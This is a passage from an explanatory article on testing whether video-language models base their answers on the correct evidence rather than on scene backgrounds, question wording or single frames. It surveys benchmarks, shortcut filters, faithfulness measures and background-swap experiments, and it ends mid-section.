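# Testing whether video models answer from the right evidence: annotated causal regions, counterfactual videos and their limits

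## What it means to answer from the right evidence in a video

A video understanding benchmark is a fixed set of clips, each with a task and a correct answer. Researchers use it to compare AI models, usually by the share of tasks each model gets right. A model can score well by detecting the event that decides the answer, or by relying on the scenery, a single revealing frame, or the wording of the question and its answer options. Research on evidence use tries to distinguish between these possibilities, with methods that come partly from computer vision and partly from older work on explanation and causation.

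### Clips, frames and scores

One recurring task is action classification, in which the model assigns a clip one label from a closed list. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) has 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video, covering 400 action classes. The older *UCF101* (2012) has 13,320 clips in 101 classes. The other recurring task is multiple-choice video question answering, in which the model receives a clip, a question and several options, and returns one option. A current example is *Video-MME-v2* (2026), which has 800 videos, four questions per video and eight options per question.

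Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. With k equally likely options, the chance level is 1/k, so it is 12.5% for eight options and 0.25% for 400 evenly represented classes. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) measured 68.2% accuracy on *Video-MME-v2* for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model that accepts video directly, in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*.

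Most models in this literature are video-language models, which take sampled video frames and text as input and answer in text. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which a video encoder turns the frames into numerical features, a connector converts these into a sequence that a language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. Sampling is needed because the language model can take only a limited amount of input. Piercy and colleagues sampled one frame per second by default, which leaves about ten frames of a Kinetics clip. A brief event can fall between two frames, and heavy compression can erase a small object, so evidence in the video may never reach the model.

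The recorded answer also gives limited information about the evidence in a video. For Kinetics, paid annotators watched each clip without sound and said whether they could see a person performing the named action. Clips needed three yes votes out of at most five to be included. The label therefore shows that the action is visible somewhere in the clip, but not where or when, or what other clues would have revealed it.

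### A violinist on a baseball field

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) gives the example of a person playing the violin on a baseball field. A model may label this clip "playing baseball" because of the place. Models have to choose between similar labels in real datasets, since Kinetics has the classes "playing violin" and "catching or throwing baseball", and UCF101 has "Playing Violin" and "Baseball Pitch".

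Suppose a video shows a person playing the violin on a baseball field. The question is "What is the person doing?" and the options are playing the violin, throwing a baseball, mowing the lawn, washing dishes and swimming. The evidence is the content that makes the correct answer correct, here the hands, the instrument and the bow moving across the strings. The grass, the bases and the fence are background. A static cue is anything that a single frame shows, such as a place, an object or clothing. Static cues can be part of the evidence, like the violin, or outside it, like the field. One frame with a violin under a chin nearly settles this question, but it would not settle whether the person is playing or posing, because that depends on whether the bow moves.

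A model can also answer correctly from the wording of the question and options alone. If the question were "Which instrument is the person playing?" and only one option named an instrument, a model could choose it without the video. A model's accuracy when it gets the question and options but no video is called blind accuracy. Piercy and colleagues found blind accuracy well above chance on all six benchmarks they examined.

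The evidence for an answer depends on the question. In a clip of someone playing the violin on a baseball field, the bow stroke shows what the person is doing, and the field shows where they are. For a given question, *Invariant Grounding for Video Question Answering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) splits the video into a causal scene, which holds the information critical to the answer, and its complement. Given the question and the causal scene, the correct answer must be independent of the complement. For example, "playing the violin" stays correct if a beach replaces the baseball field. In collected data, however, the causal scene and its complement are correlated. In the paper's example, most videos with a running track have the answer "race", so a model trained on them can answer "race" for a clip of a man jumping on a track.

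Li and colleagues split the video only by time, into clips. Later tests use a narrower unit, the causal region, which is the stretch of time and the area of the frame that an annotator or a program has marked as containing the evidence. Everything outside it is background. *CaST-Bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,066 questions about causes and effects, marks these regions with time spans and boxes. The evidence lasts 5.65 seconds on average in videos averaging 13.68 seconds, and covers 8.3% of the frame. Most of the video is therefore background, and something in it might also predict the answer.

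A counterfactual variant is a version of a video in which one factor changes and the rest stays as constant as possible, for instance the same violinist making the same bow strokes in front of a concert stage. A faithfulness subset is the part of a benchmark that has annotated causal regions or counterfactual variants, so researchers can use it to test what correct answers are based on.

### Shortcuts

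The baseball-field error is an example of shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For example, a network may recognise cows in ordinary photographs but miss a cow on a beach, because grass predicted "cow" in its training data. For video tests, it is more convenient to use "shortcut" to mean a cue that predicts the correct answer in a dataset without being the evidence for it.

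Geirhos and colleagues also show why ordinary testing misses the problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task in at least three ways, by using shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or location. A test set drawn the same way as the training set preserves all three regularities, so each rule works equally well on it. Performance fell to chance only when the researchers broke the link between location and category, which revealed that the network had learned location.

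Video datasets offer the same opportunity, partly because of how people assemble them. To find the right ten seconds in a long YouTube video, Kay and colleagues ran image classifiers over individual frames and cut clips around the highest-scoring ones. They considered whether this made the clips less varied and thought it did not. Still, a typical Kinetics clip has at its centre a frame that an image classifier had already matched to the action. Their own baselines also classified many clips correctly without using motion. A network that processed single frames separately and averaged its predictions reached 56.0% accuracy on the 400 classes, and adding a second network for motion raised this to 61.0%. These are 2017 systems, and many of the single-frame successes may have relied on the object in the person's hands, which is good evidence. The figures measure how well a network can do from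 appearance alone, but they don't identify which part of the appearance it used.

### Why accuracy hides the route

In a hypothetical example, two models answer 100 questions with five options each. When a model finds no usable cue, it guesses, and one guess in five is right.

| How the answer came about | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, from the evidence | 60 | 20 |
| Correct, from the background | 5 | 35 |
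| Correct, from the wording | 5 | 15 |
| Correct, by luck | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | 24 | 24 |
| **Accuracy** | **76%** | **76%** |

Accuracy is the sum of the four kinds of correct answer, so it does not show how many there are of each. If every background were replaced with one that points to a wrong option and nothing else changed, Model A would lose five answers and fall to 71%, while Model B would lose 35 and fall to 41%. Wu and colleagues point out that total accuracy on real benchmarks also does not show that a model used the intended evidence, since a model can answer many of the questions from text, a single frame or static appearance.

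An obvious fix is to subtract the score a shortcut can achieve. In *Video-Index*, an audit of 115 video benchmarks, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare a model's score with that of the strongest "attacker", a system that sees only part of the input, such as the text. They add that a positive difference rules out only the shortcuts tested. In the invented example, a text-only attacker that exploits the same 15 wording cues as Model B and guesses on the other 85 questions would score 15 + 17 = 32%. Model B scores 44 points higher, although only 20 of its answers came from the evidence. Most of the difference comes from the background, which was not tested.

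Stricter scoring can reduce the credit a model gets for lucky guesses. *Video-MME-v2* asks its questions in groups of four. In the groups that test one skill from several sides, N correct answers earn (N/4)² of the credit, so two correct answers earn a quarter. Piercy and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash drops from 68.2% to 51.5 under the benchmark's group scoring. But a model that can answer all four questions about a video with the same shortcut still earns full marks.

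### Faithful and plausible explanations

A model's own explanation may not show which evidence it used. Many video-language models can write out their reasons, and some can point to a moment or a box. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a model that picked "playing the violin" because of the option list may still write that the person draws a bow across the strings, which is convincing and true of the video but isn't why the model chose that answer.

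Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness. People need explanations because they cannot see the model's process, so they can only rate how plausible an explanation is. Testing whether explanations help users do a task better does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system decided.

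They extend the warning to reference answers supplied by people, which complicates any benchmark with marked evidence. An annotator's box records where a person thinks the answer lies. If a model's box matches it, the model's explanation is plausible, but the model may not have used that region to produce its answer. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, found this gap when they trained small models to cite a box for each step of reasoning. On everyday videos, the boxes agreed with an object detector, but blacking them out changed barely more answers than blacking out equal areas elsewhere.

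An annotated region is useful mainly because researchers can remove it, or keep only that region, and see how the model responds. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss such erasure tests and note that the tests rely on an assumption they do not endorse, that different parts of the input contribute independently. They also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, because almost any explanation fails a strict yes-or-no standard in some case.

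### Necessary and sufficient evidence

Interventions of this kind test whether evidence is necessary, meaning that removing it changes the answer, and whether it is sufficient, meaning that it alone preserves the answer. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) stresses that, in this use, the terms describe the behaviour of a fixed trained model, not causes in the world. For example, a bow stroke makes "playing the violin" true whether or not a particular model needs it to give that answer. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) turns both ideas into probabilities over a chosen set of inputs. For a cue c and an answer y, sufficiency is the probability of answer y when c is present, P(y | c). Necessity is the probability that c is present when the answer is y, P(c | y).

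Getting the correct answer from the background alone does not prove that a model used the background when it saw the full video. Suppose the violinist is now on a concert stage, so that instrument and place agree, and two models choose from the same five options as before. The instrument-first model names the action that fits the object in the person's hands, and uses the place only if no object is visible. The place-first model does the reverse.

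| Version of the clip | Instrument-first model | Place-first model |
|---|---|---|
| Violin and stage visible | playing the violin | playing the violin |
| Violin visible, stage hidden | playing the violin | playing the violin |
| Violin hidden, stage visible | playing the violin | playing the violin |
| Both hidden | washing dishes (a guess) | washing dishes (a guess) |
| Violin visible, baseball field behind | playing the violin | throwing a baseball |

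The two models are indistinguishable in the first four rows. If those rows are weighted equally, the formulas of Watson and colleagues give both the stage and the violin a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 2/3, for both models. Yet the instrument-first model never used the stage on the original clip. Philosophers call this pattern preemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who both aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other, seeing this, holds back. The second assassin would have been enough to kill the dictator but did not cause the death. Removing the first assassin would not save the dictator either, because the second would then fire. Similarly, an answer that stays the same when the violin is removed does not prove that the model had ignored the violin, because the model may have used the stage instead.

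Only the last row separates the two models, because the cues disagree there. Even then, we have to assume that a model follows the same rule on an odd clip as on a normal one. Real models also might not rank their cues at all. A model that adds up support from the instrument and the place would have used both on the concert stage, and its answer on the baseball field would depend on which cue has more weight.

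Researchers have tested evidence use in two basic ways. The first is to change the video. Zhou and colleagues used clips that show a person from one action class in front of the scene of another, and counted how often models named the action that belongs to the scene. Such variants can set two cues against each other, but the edited clip may look strange enough to affect the model's answer for unrelated reasons. The second is to mark the evidence in the original video, as Zhang and colleagues did with their spans and boxes. A tester can then compare the marked region with the one a model points to (an ability known as grounding), or hide the region and see whether the answer changes. The results depend on how complete the marking is. If the annotator missed a second place where the violin is visible, hiding the first shows little about which evidence the model used.

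## Tests that show which questions need the video at all

Editing videos and marking evidence both take a lot of work. A cheaper test is to withhold part of the input and see which questions models can still answer. If a model can answer a question without the video, a correct answer to it is poor evidence that the model used the video. Researchers screen benchmarks this way, usually in five steps:

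1. Run one or more models on the question and options alone (the blind test).
2. Run them on a single frame, often the middle one.
3. Run them on the frames in random order.
4. Run them on written captions of the frames in place of the video.
5. Drop the items that the models answer correctly in any of these conditions, and keep the rest as a new test set.

Each condition removes different information. A model that answers correctly without the video must be relying on the wording, general knowledge or luck. A single frame adds static cues but no motion. Shuffling the sampled frames removes only their order. Captions keep only what the captioning model described, typically the objects and the place.

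### How far a cue goes on its own

The simplest use of such a test is to score a whole dataset. Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, define the scene representation bias of an action dataset as

B_scene = log(accuracy from scene features / chance accuracy).

Scene bias in UCF101 can be measured by training a simple linear classifier to name the action using only the output, 2,048 numbers, of an image network trained to recognise places. The classifier reached 59.7% accuracy, against a chance level of 1.0%, so the bias is log(59.7/1.0) = 4.09, using the natural log. A dataset whose scene features predicted the action no better than chance would score log(1) = 0.

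The highest possible value depends on the number of classes. A perfect scene classifier would score about 4.6 on 101 classes but only 1.6 on five, so it makes little sense to compare values across datasets with different numbers of classes. A network trained on places can also respond to people and objects in the frame, so 59.7% may overstate how much the background alone reveals about the class.

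For multiple-choice questions, *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues, 2026) uses differences instead of a ratio. Its Blind Gap is blind accuracy minus chance accuracy, and its Visual Gain is accuracy with video minus blind accuracy. The paper applies both measures to four benchmarks about traffic accidents. The figures below are averages over four video-language models, in percent or percentage points.

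| Benchmark | Blind accuracy | Accuracy with video | Blind Gap | Visual Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 53.25 | 48.64 | 33.25 | −4.62 |
| VRU-Accident | 46.91 | 62.61 | 21.91 | 15.70 |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 30.89 | 42.71 | 5.89 | 11.83 |
| AccidentBench | 29.97 | 33.05 | 4.73 | 3.09 |

On MM-AU, the models did worse when they were shown the accident. Sparse sampling does not seem to be the reason, because one model's accuracy kept falling as the number of frames rose from 8 to 64 and then 256. Repetitive answers explain part of the high blind score, since one stock answer is correct 234 times in the dataset. VRU-Accident has a high Blind Gap and the highest Visual Gain, so models can be more accurate with the video even when a benchmark is partly solvable from text.

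The audit by Song and colleagues covers far more benchmarks. They count a benchmark as broken when an attacker comes within five percentage points of a reference model that gets the full video. Attackers given no frames broke 35 of the 115 benchmarks, including 17 that they broke with only the answer options. Only 38 withstood every attack. The researchers ran all the single-frame and caption tests on 78 benchmarks, where captions were enough to break 23 and a single frame was enough to break eight.

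Shuffling the frames had surprisingly little effect. On the 51 benchmarks with this test, models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy. A model can still need the video when frame order doesn't matter. To answer "Which instrument is the person playing?", for example, it has to see the instrument.

### Screening question by question

An average cannot show which questions to drop, so the tests need to be applied to individual questions. In *Video-Oasis*, Lim, Shim and colleagues (2026) applied six tests to 24,416 questions from 14 benchmarks. They ran three models on each test and flagged a question if all three answered it correctly on the same test. Chance accuracy across the questions is 25.6%.

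| Test | What the models receive | Accuracy of the three models | Questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | question and options | 33.5–36.2% | 2,751 |
| Audio | transcript of the speech | 45.9–47.6% | 1,685 |
| Narrative | eight captions in order | 42.6–45.0% | 6,703 |
| Centre frame | the middle frame | 40.2–43.0% | 5,882 |
| Shuffling | 128 frames in random order | 50.7–52.4% | 8,280 |
| Bag of frames | 32 frames, each matched separately to the options | 31.4–32.8% | 4,309 |

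The audio test covers only the benchmarks with usable speech, and many questions failed several tests. After some manual corrections, 11,332 questions remained. The paper's first version therefore reports that models can solve 54% of the samples (55% in the revised abstract) without visual input or temporal context. The blind test flagged only 11% of the questions. The largest group came from the shuffling test, where the models could see everything except the order, so the 54% figure doesn't mean that half the questions can be answered without the video.

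The manual corrections give a rare measurement of how often a filter is wrong. The shuffling test had flagged 1,758 questions that passed the other five tests. Annotators reviewed them and restored 804, or 46%, because the order of events did matter. The models may have guessed or worked out the order from the frames, as a person could with shuffled pictures of a glass being emptied. Annotators checked only the shuffling test, so the error rates of the other five are unknown.

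Scores on the remaining questions are much lower. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with seven billion parameters, scored 29.2% on them, down from 51.2% on the full set. GPT-4o scored 27.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 46.7%. Lim and colleagues describe the best models as barely better than random guessing. That description fits GPT-4o, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21 points above chance. All of these models are at least a year old, so the scores don't show how hard the questions are for current models.

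Action classification needs a different test, because there is no question text to give the answer away. Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues (2025) tested how much the objects in a clip reveal about the action in *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions*. One model described eight frames of each clip, and a language model reduced the descriptions to lists of objects. A third model, which turns text into numerical features, then matched the lists to the action labels. Without training on either dataset, this method reached 63.3% accuracy on UCF101 and 45.9% on Kinetics from the object lists alone. Training a linear classifier on each dataset's object lists raised accuracy to 80.3% and 60.7%.

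The researchers attribute such success to two biases, which they call common sense bias and dataset bias. Common sense bias is at work when a piano suggests "playing piano", a link anyone would make. Dataset bias is at work when a mirror or a bunch of flowers suggests "applying makeup", a link made only by a system that has learned the patterns in one dataset. The rise after training shows how much dataset bias can add to that success.

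Shvetsova and colleagues built their debiased test sets by training three classifiers on resampled training data for each of three prompts, then removing a clip only if all nine classifiers got it right from the objects. This removed 73% of the UCF101 test clips and 55% of the Kinetics ones, but only 7% of those in Something-Something v2, a dataset of simple hand movements designed to avoid such cues. On the remaining Kinetics clips, one video model's score fell from 61.4% to 36.9% and another's from 85.0% to 71.9%. Some classes lost far more clips than others, so the researchers also made versions that keep the original class proportions. On the Kinetics version, the same two models scored 45.2% and 75.5%, so part of the larger drops probably came from the changed mix of classes.

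This filter also removes clips in which the object is proper evidence, like the violin in the violinist's hands. The debiased sets test whether a model can recognise actions when a list of objects isn't enough. A large drop in accuracy on these sets doesn't prove that the model relied on the wrong objects in the original videos.

### Lucky guesses

A filter that drops questions a model answers correctly without the video will also drop some that the model guessed by luck. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with five options each, and 450 of them need the video. A model that can't see the video will guess about one in five of those 450 correctly, so filtering on a single run discards about 90 good questions. If the filter instead drops only questions the model answers correctly three runs in a row, and the guesses are independent, the chance of three lucky guesses is 0.2³ = 0.008, and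 the filter discards about 4.

The stricter rule also misses more bad questions. Suppose each run finds the shortcut in 80% of the other 550 questions and guesses on the rest, so that it answers 84% correctly. One run then catches 462 of the 550. All three runs answer only 0.84³ = 59% of them correctly, or 326.

| Rule for dropping a question | Questions needing the video that remain | Shortcut questions that remain | Share of the remaining set that needs the video |
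|---|---|---|---|
| One correct run | 360 | 88 | 80% |
| Three correct runs | 446 | 224 | 67% |

The better rule depends on whether losing good questions is worse than keeping bad ones. The benefit of three runs also depends on whether the guesses are independent. One model run three times with no randomness gives the same answer each time, so the filter again discards 90 good questions. Different models may also share habits, such as choosing the longest option. Changing the order of the options between runs should help, since Song and colleagues found that reordering changed one eight-billion-parameter model's choice on a median of 37% of items.

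Using more tests raises the number of questions removed by chance again. Lim and colleagues remove a question only if three models all answer it correctly on the same test, but they run six tests. If the models guessed independently at chance level, each test would remove 1.7% of the questions, and all six would remove nearly 10%. Lim and colleagues also report a looser rule, which flags a question if any one model answers it correctly on any test. This rule flags 92.7% of the questions on average. Random answers would flag about 99%, so the figure is weak evidence about the benchmarks, though Lim and colleagues take it as a sign that the benchmarks' makers paid too little attention to space and time.

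Korkut and colleagues try to reduce the effect of luck by using the models' confidence. Their Shortcut Score for a question is S = T − V. The first part, T, is high when text-only models answer correctly and confidently:

T = average over text-only models of [1 if correct, 0 if not] × (1 − H),

where H measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the options, from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (evenly spread). The second part, V, measures how much the video helps:

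V = average over video-language models of [P(correct answer with video) − P(correct answer without video)] / (1 − 1/K),

where K is the number of options. They keep a question if S is at most 0.1.

For example, suppose that two of three text-only models answer a five-option question correctly, with H at 0.4 and 0.7, and the third is wrong. Then T = (0.6 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.3. If the video raises the average probability of the correct answer from 0.4 to 0.8, V = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and S = −0.2. The question stays, even though most text-only models answered it correctly. But a low score doesn't prove that the video helps, because a question that no model can answer with or without the video has T = 0 and V close to 0, so it usually stays too.

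On MM-AU, this rule kept 836 of 2,453 questions. For a model not used in the filtering, the Blind Gap fell from 25.70 to 10.38 and the Visual Gain rose from −0.24 to 7.42. Korkut and colleagues argue that their rule is better than B-Clean, which drops every question a model answers correctly without the video. They report a Visual Gain of −19.91 on the questions B-Clean kept, and conclude that B-Clean discards visually useful questions.

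That number doesn't fit their definitions. They report 23.54% accuracy with video and a Blind Gap of −5.02 for the same questions. With chance at 20%, blind accuracy would be 14.98% and the Visual Gain +8.56. The same calculation on VRU-Accident gives +30.60, where they report −10.65. Both recalculated gains are higher than the gains from their own rule. At least one figure in each set must be wrong, so the comparison can't show which filter is better.

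### The remaining questions depend on the filter

A filter removes the questions that particular models could solve, so the remaining set depends on which models were used. For their final test set, Song and colleagues removed questions that Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, could answer from the text, the options or one frame. After further screening, they kept the 840 hardest questions whose answers another model had verified. On these, Qwen3-VL-8B has a blind accuracy of 1.4%, while Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, has 21.3%.

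Claude's 21.3% is about what guessing among four or five options would give, so it is not evidence that Claude found text cues the weaker model had missed, though it may have found some. Qwen3-VL-8B's 1.4% is far below guessing because the filter had already removed the questions it got right, including those it got right by luck. Its blind accuracy on this set is therefore not a fair baseline for its own accuracy with video or for any other model's.

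Another step in the same screening removed questions that a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-2B, could answer from 32 frames, whether shuffled or in the correct order. A model that answers from frames in the correct order may have understood the video. This step therefore removes easy questions along with questions that have shortcuts, so a low score on the final set partly reflects how hard the remaining questions are.

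Lim and colleagues checked whether their filter just selects hard questions. They collected the 6,609 questions that their three strongest models all got wrong and found an overlap of 44.6% with the questions the filter had kept. The two sets are clearly different, but the filter does partly select for difficulty. Models that solved a question under one of the restricted tests also solved it under normal conditions about 76% of the time, so removing such questions lowers scores regardless of why the models solved them.

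A better check used 2,945 questions for which the relevant time span was known. When the researchers gave the model Eagle2.5 only that span, its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.8% on the questions the filter had kept, and from 78.0% to 80.8% on those it had dropped. Part of this difference arises because the model had fewer errors left to fix on the dropped questions. But even as a share of those errors, the net gain was larger on the kept questions, at 24% compared with 13%. This suggests that the kept questions depend more on finding the right moment.

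Lim and colleagues also replaced most of their filter models and found a 90% overlap between the old and new sets of flagged questions. The replacements were mostly weaker than the originals, and the bag-of-frames test used the same three models as before. The result shows that the filter is stable among open models of roughly that strength. A much stronger model could find shortcuts that all of them missed, which would shrink the set again. The overlap also doesn't show whether the set still represents the original benchmark.

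### Needing the video and needing the right part of it

Some filters also test whether it matters which frames a model sees. *TempCore* (Ok and Lee, 2025) used an image-text model to score how well each frame matches the question and its correct answer. Eight video-language models then answered each question twice, once with the 32 best-matching frames and once with the 32 worst. A question's Frame Selection Sensitivity is the share of models that got it right with the best frames minus the share that got it right with the worst. If six of the eight are right with the best frames and three with the worst, the sensitivity is (6 − 3)/8 = 0.375.

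They count a question as temporally sensitive if this value is above 0.15 or below −0.15, and fewer than half of the models can answer it from blank grey frames. Only 5.5% of the questions in MVBench, a benchmark of short clips, meet both conditions, compared with 31.0% in MLVU, which has long videos. The figure is low for short clips because even the 32 worst frames show most of what happens, so a question can need the video without being sensitive to the choice of frames.

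Ok and Lee say that this sensitivity is necessary but not sufficient for a question to require temporal reasoning. Their claim that it is necessary is doubtful, because they also say their measure can miss questions about the order or duration of events.

All of these tests give or withhold whole frames, or text about them, so they can't separate the evidence from the background when both are in the same frame. The question about the violinist on the concert stage passes the blind test because a model that can't see the video has to guess. The best-matching frames would show both the violin and the stage, so choosing frames by relevance doesn't show which of the two a model uses.

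The single-frame test might remove this question, but it wouldn't show which cue the model used, because a single frame contains both.

UCF101 shows that a test item can require the video without requiring the right part of it. A model given only the list of 101 classes and no clip can do no better than about 1%, so practically every item needs the video. Yet Choi and colleagues classified 59.7% of the clips from scene features alone.

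## Swapping the background behind the actor

To find out whether a model recognises a violinist from the violin or from the concert stage, a tester has to change one and keep the other. A direct way is to cut the person out of the clip and paste them into a different scene. Chung, Wu and Russakovsky automated this in their 2022 paper *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* and called it the Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT). They designed it for action classifiers, which were then the main kind of video model, and ran it on Kinetics.

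### How HAT builds and scores its clips

HAT starts from clips with known action labels and needs no further annotation:

1. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to people in each frame.
2. An inpainting model, which fills gaps in a picture with plausible content, replaces the people with invented scenery. The result is a background-only clip.
3. A separate copy keeps the people and turns everything else into one flat colour, which gives a human-only clip. The colour is the average of the whole dataset, because the average of a single clip could reveal the place (green for a sports field, for example).
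4. The people from one clip go on top of the background-only version of another clip. The result is an action-swap clip.

The new background can come from another clip of the same class, from a random other class, from one of the five classes with the most similar scenes, or from one of the 200 classes with the least similar scenes. HAT measures scene similarity by running a place-recognition network on the clips and comparing the average predictions for each class.

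A swap only makes sense if the person is visible but doesn't fill the picture. HAT therefore keeps only clips in which people cover 5% to 50% of every frame, which leaves 5,631 of the 19,877 Kinetics validation clips. Each of these clips gets three different backgrounds. The background-only and human-only tests use the full validation set.

HAT has four main scores:

- Background-only ratio = accuracy on background-only clips / accuracy on the original clips
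- Human-only ratio = accuracy on human-only clips / accuracy on the original clips
- Swap human accuracy = share of swapped clips for which the model names the person's action
- Swap background error = share of swapped clips for which the model names the background's action

If the edited video shows a violinist on a baseball field, a prediction of "playing violin" counts towards swap human accuracy, and "catching or throwing baseball" counts towards swap background error. Any other prediction counts towards neither.

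### What the swaps did to 74 classifiers

Chung and colleagues tested 74 published models, all trained on Kinetics. With random backgrounds, the models named the person's action in 16.8% of clips on average and the background's action in 29.5%. In the other 54%, they named another action.

SlowFast-Res101, a network that processes each clip at two frame rates, was one of the most accurate models on the original clips. Its scores, in percent, show how much the choice of background matters.

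| Version of the clip | Names the person's action | Names the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1 | same class |
| Background only | 56.1 | same class |
| Pasted onto the same class | 69.6 | same class |
| Pasted onto a class with similar scenes | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| Pasted onto a random class | 18.2 | 33.6 |
| Pasted onto a class with dissimilar scenes | 15.4 | 40.0 |

The fairer comparison is between 69.6% and 18.2%, because the 78.1% figure covers all the validation clips and the 18.2% figure covers only the filtered ones. The 69.6% and 18.2% figures come from the same people and the same cutting and pasting, so on these clips the 51-point difference must come from the effect of the surroundings on the model's answers.

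HAT's segmentation marks only people, however, so swapping the background also removes the objects they are using. Someone drinking coffee loses the mug, and a violinist moved to a baseball field makes bowing motions without a violin, while a bat or a ball may still be lying on the grass. The violin is part of the evidence for "playing violin", so a random swap removes much of that evidence. A swap within the same class often puts a similar object back in the picture, though not necessarily in the person's hands. Part of the 51 points may therefore come from losing the object. Chung and colleagues mention the mug and suggest cutting out a box around the person instead, but a box would also include some of the old background.

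Pasting also leaves artefacts, such as unnatural edges around the figure, mismatched lighting, or a person who is too large for the room or floats above the floor. The 69.6% shows that the model can handle such flaws when the scene supports the answer. It may do worse when the scene doesn't, because the damaged figure is then its only evidence for the right answer. The many answers that named a third action would fit this explanation, though with 400 classes some are probably near misses, such as naming the wrong instrument.

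Training choices made smaller differences. For TSN, a network with no real model of motion, the background-only ratio was 0.679 with eight frames per video and 0.694 with three. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model trained on fewer frames learns less about movement. Their explanation is plausible, but the difference is small, and they compared published models instead of retraining them under identical settings.

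Pre-training one 152-layer network on 65 million social-media videos raised its swap human accuracy from 19.5% to about 25%, but its swap background error also rose, from 30.8% to 32.1%. Both can rise when fewer answers name a third action. This example contradicts Zhou and colleagues, who later reused HAT and describe the two scores as moving in opposite directions. A more useful figure is the share of answers naming the person's action, among those that name either that action or the one associated with the background. For the average of the 74 models, it is 16.8 / (16.8 + 29.5) = 36%.

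### Why a ratio of 0.7 is not a share of 70%

The background-only ratio of SlowFast-Res101 is 56.1 / 78.1 = 0.72, and the other models' ratios are similar. Chung and colleagues conclude that around 70% of the accuracy comes from the regions without people. The human-only ratio is around 0.3. The two ratios happen to add up to about 1, which makes them look like shares of a whole.

They are not shares of a total, because the same clip can be recognisable from the person alone and from the background alone. An earlier experiment shows how large this overlap can be. In *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) tracked the people in Kinetics clips with boxes, then greyed out either the boxes or everything outside them. They trained and tested a standard video network on each version. The figures are accuracies in percent.

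| Trained on | Tested on intact clips | Tested with people masked | Tested with background masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact clips | 74.5 | 38.7 | 45.7 |
| Clips with people masked | 65.7 | 63.9 | 41.8 |
| Clips with background masked | 65.8 | 45.7 | 65.3 |

For the network trained on intact clips, the two ratios are 38.7 / 74.5 = 0.52 and 45.7 / 74.5 = 0.61, which add up to 1.13. If each network is tested on the kind of clip it was trained on, the ratios are 0.86 and 0.88, which add up to 1.74. The sums can exceed 1 because the ratios measure how far each part of the picture is enough on its own, not its share of the accuracy, and in Kinetics either part is often enough.

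The surroundings in Kinetics carry a lot of information about the label, since a network that had never seen a person in training still classified 65.7% of intact clips correctly. A network with ordinary training classified only 38.7% correctly from the surroundings alone. That is well below HAT's 56.1%, although both tests remove the people. The two tests use different models and also remove people differently. A grey box hides the cup or guitar in someone's hands, while HAT leaves the object in place and fills the gap left by the person with natural-looking scenery. Background-only accuracy therefore depends on how much is removed along with the person and on what replaces it.

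The instrument-first model from the earlier example would even get a ratio of 1 on clips of the empty concert stage, although it ignores the stage whenever a violin is visible. Swapped clips avoid this problem by making the two cues disagree, but the model's answer then shows only which cue had the stronger effect. It doesn't show how many cues the model used, or which of them it needed on the original clip, where they agreed. Suppose a model adds up the support for each label. The bowing movement gives "playing violin" 5 points, and the baseball field gives "throwing baseball" 6 points, so the model answers "throwing baseball". If the field were worth only 4 points, the model would answer "playing violin". The model uses both cues in both cases, but HAT would count the first answer as a background error and the second as correct.

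### New backgrounds and frozen people

HAT's backgrounds always suggest an action of their own. Another test from the same year mostly avoids this by using backgrounds that belong to no action class. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, cut out the people and placed them on still images, which were photographs of places, computer-generated paintings or wavy stripes. For frame t, with x the original frame, b the new image and m a mask that is 1 on the person and 0 elsewhere, the new frame is

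new frame = m × x + (1 − m) × b.

Li and colleagues call these videos SCUBA, short for static cues in the background. A model that depends on the original scene should do badly on them. But a model can still do well without using movement, because the person's clothing, equipment and posture are unchanged. To measure this, Li and colleagues take one random frame from each SCUBA video and repeat it for the length of the clip. They call these frozen videos SCUFO, for static cues in the foreground.

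Under contrasted accuracy, a video counts as correct only if the model gets the SCUBA version right and the matching SCUFO version wrong. The idea is that a model that succeeds on the moving clip but fails on the frozen one must be relying on movement.

The combination matters for judging FAME, a training method that cuts out moving foregrounds and pastes them onto other backgrounds. Li and colleagues tested it on Kinetics with Swin-T, the small version of a video transformer. The figures are percentages.

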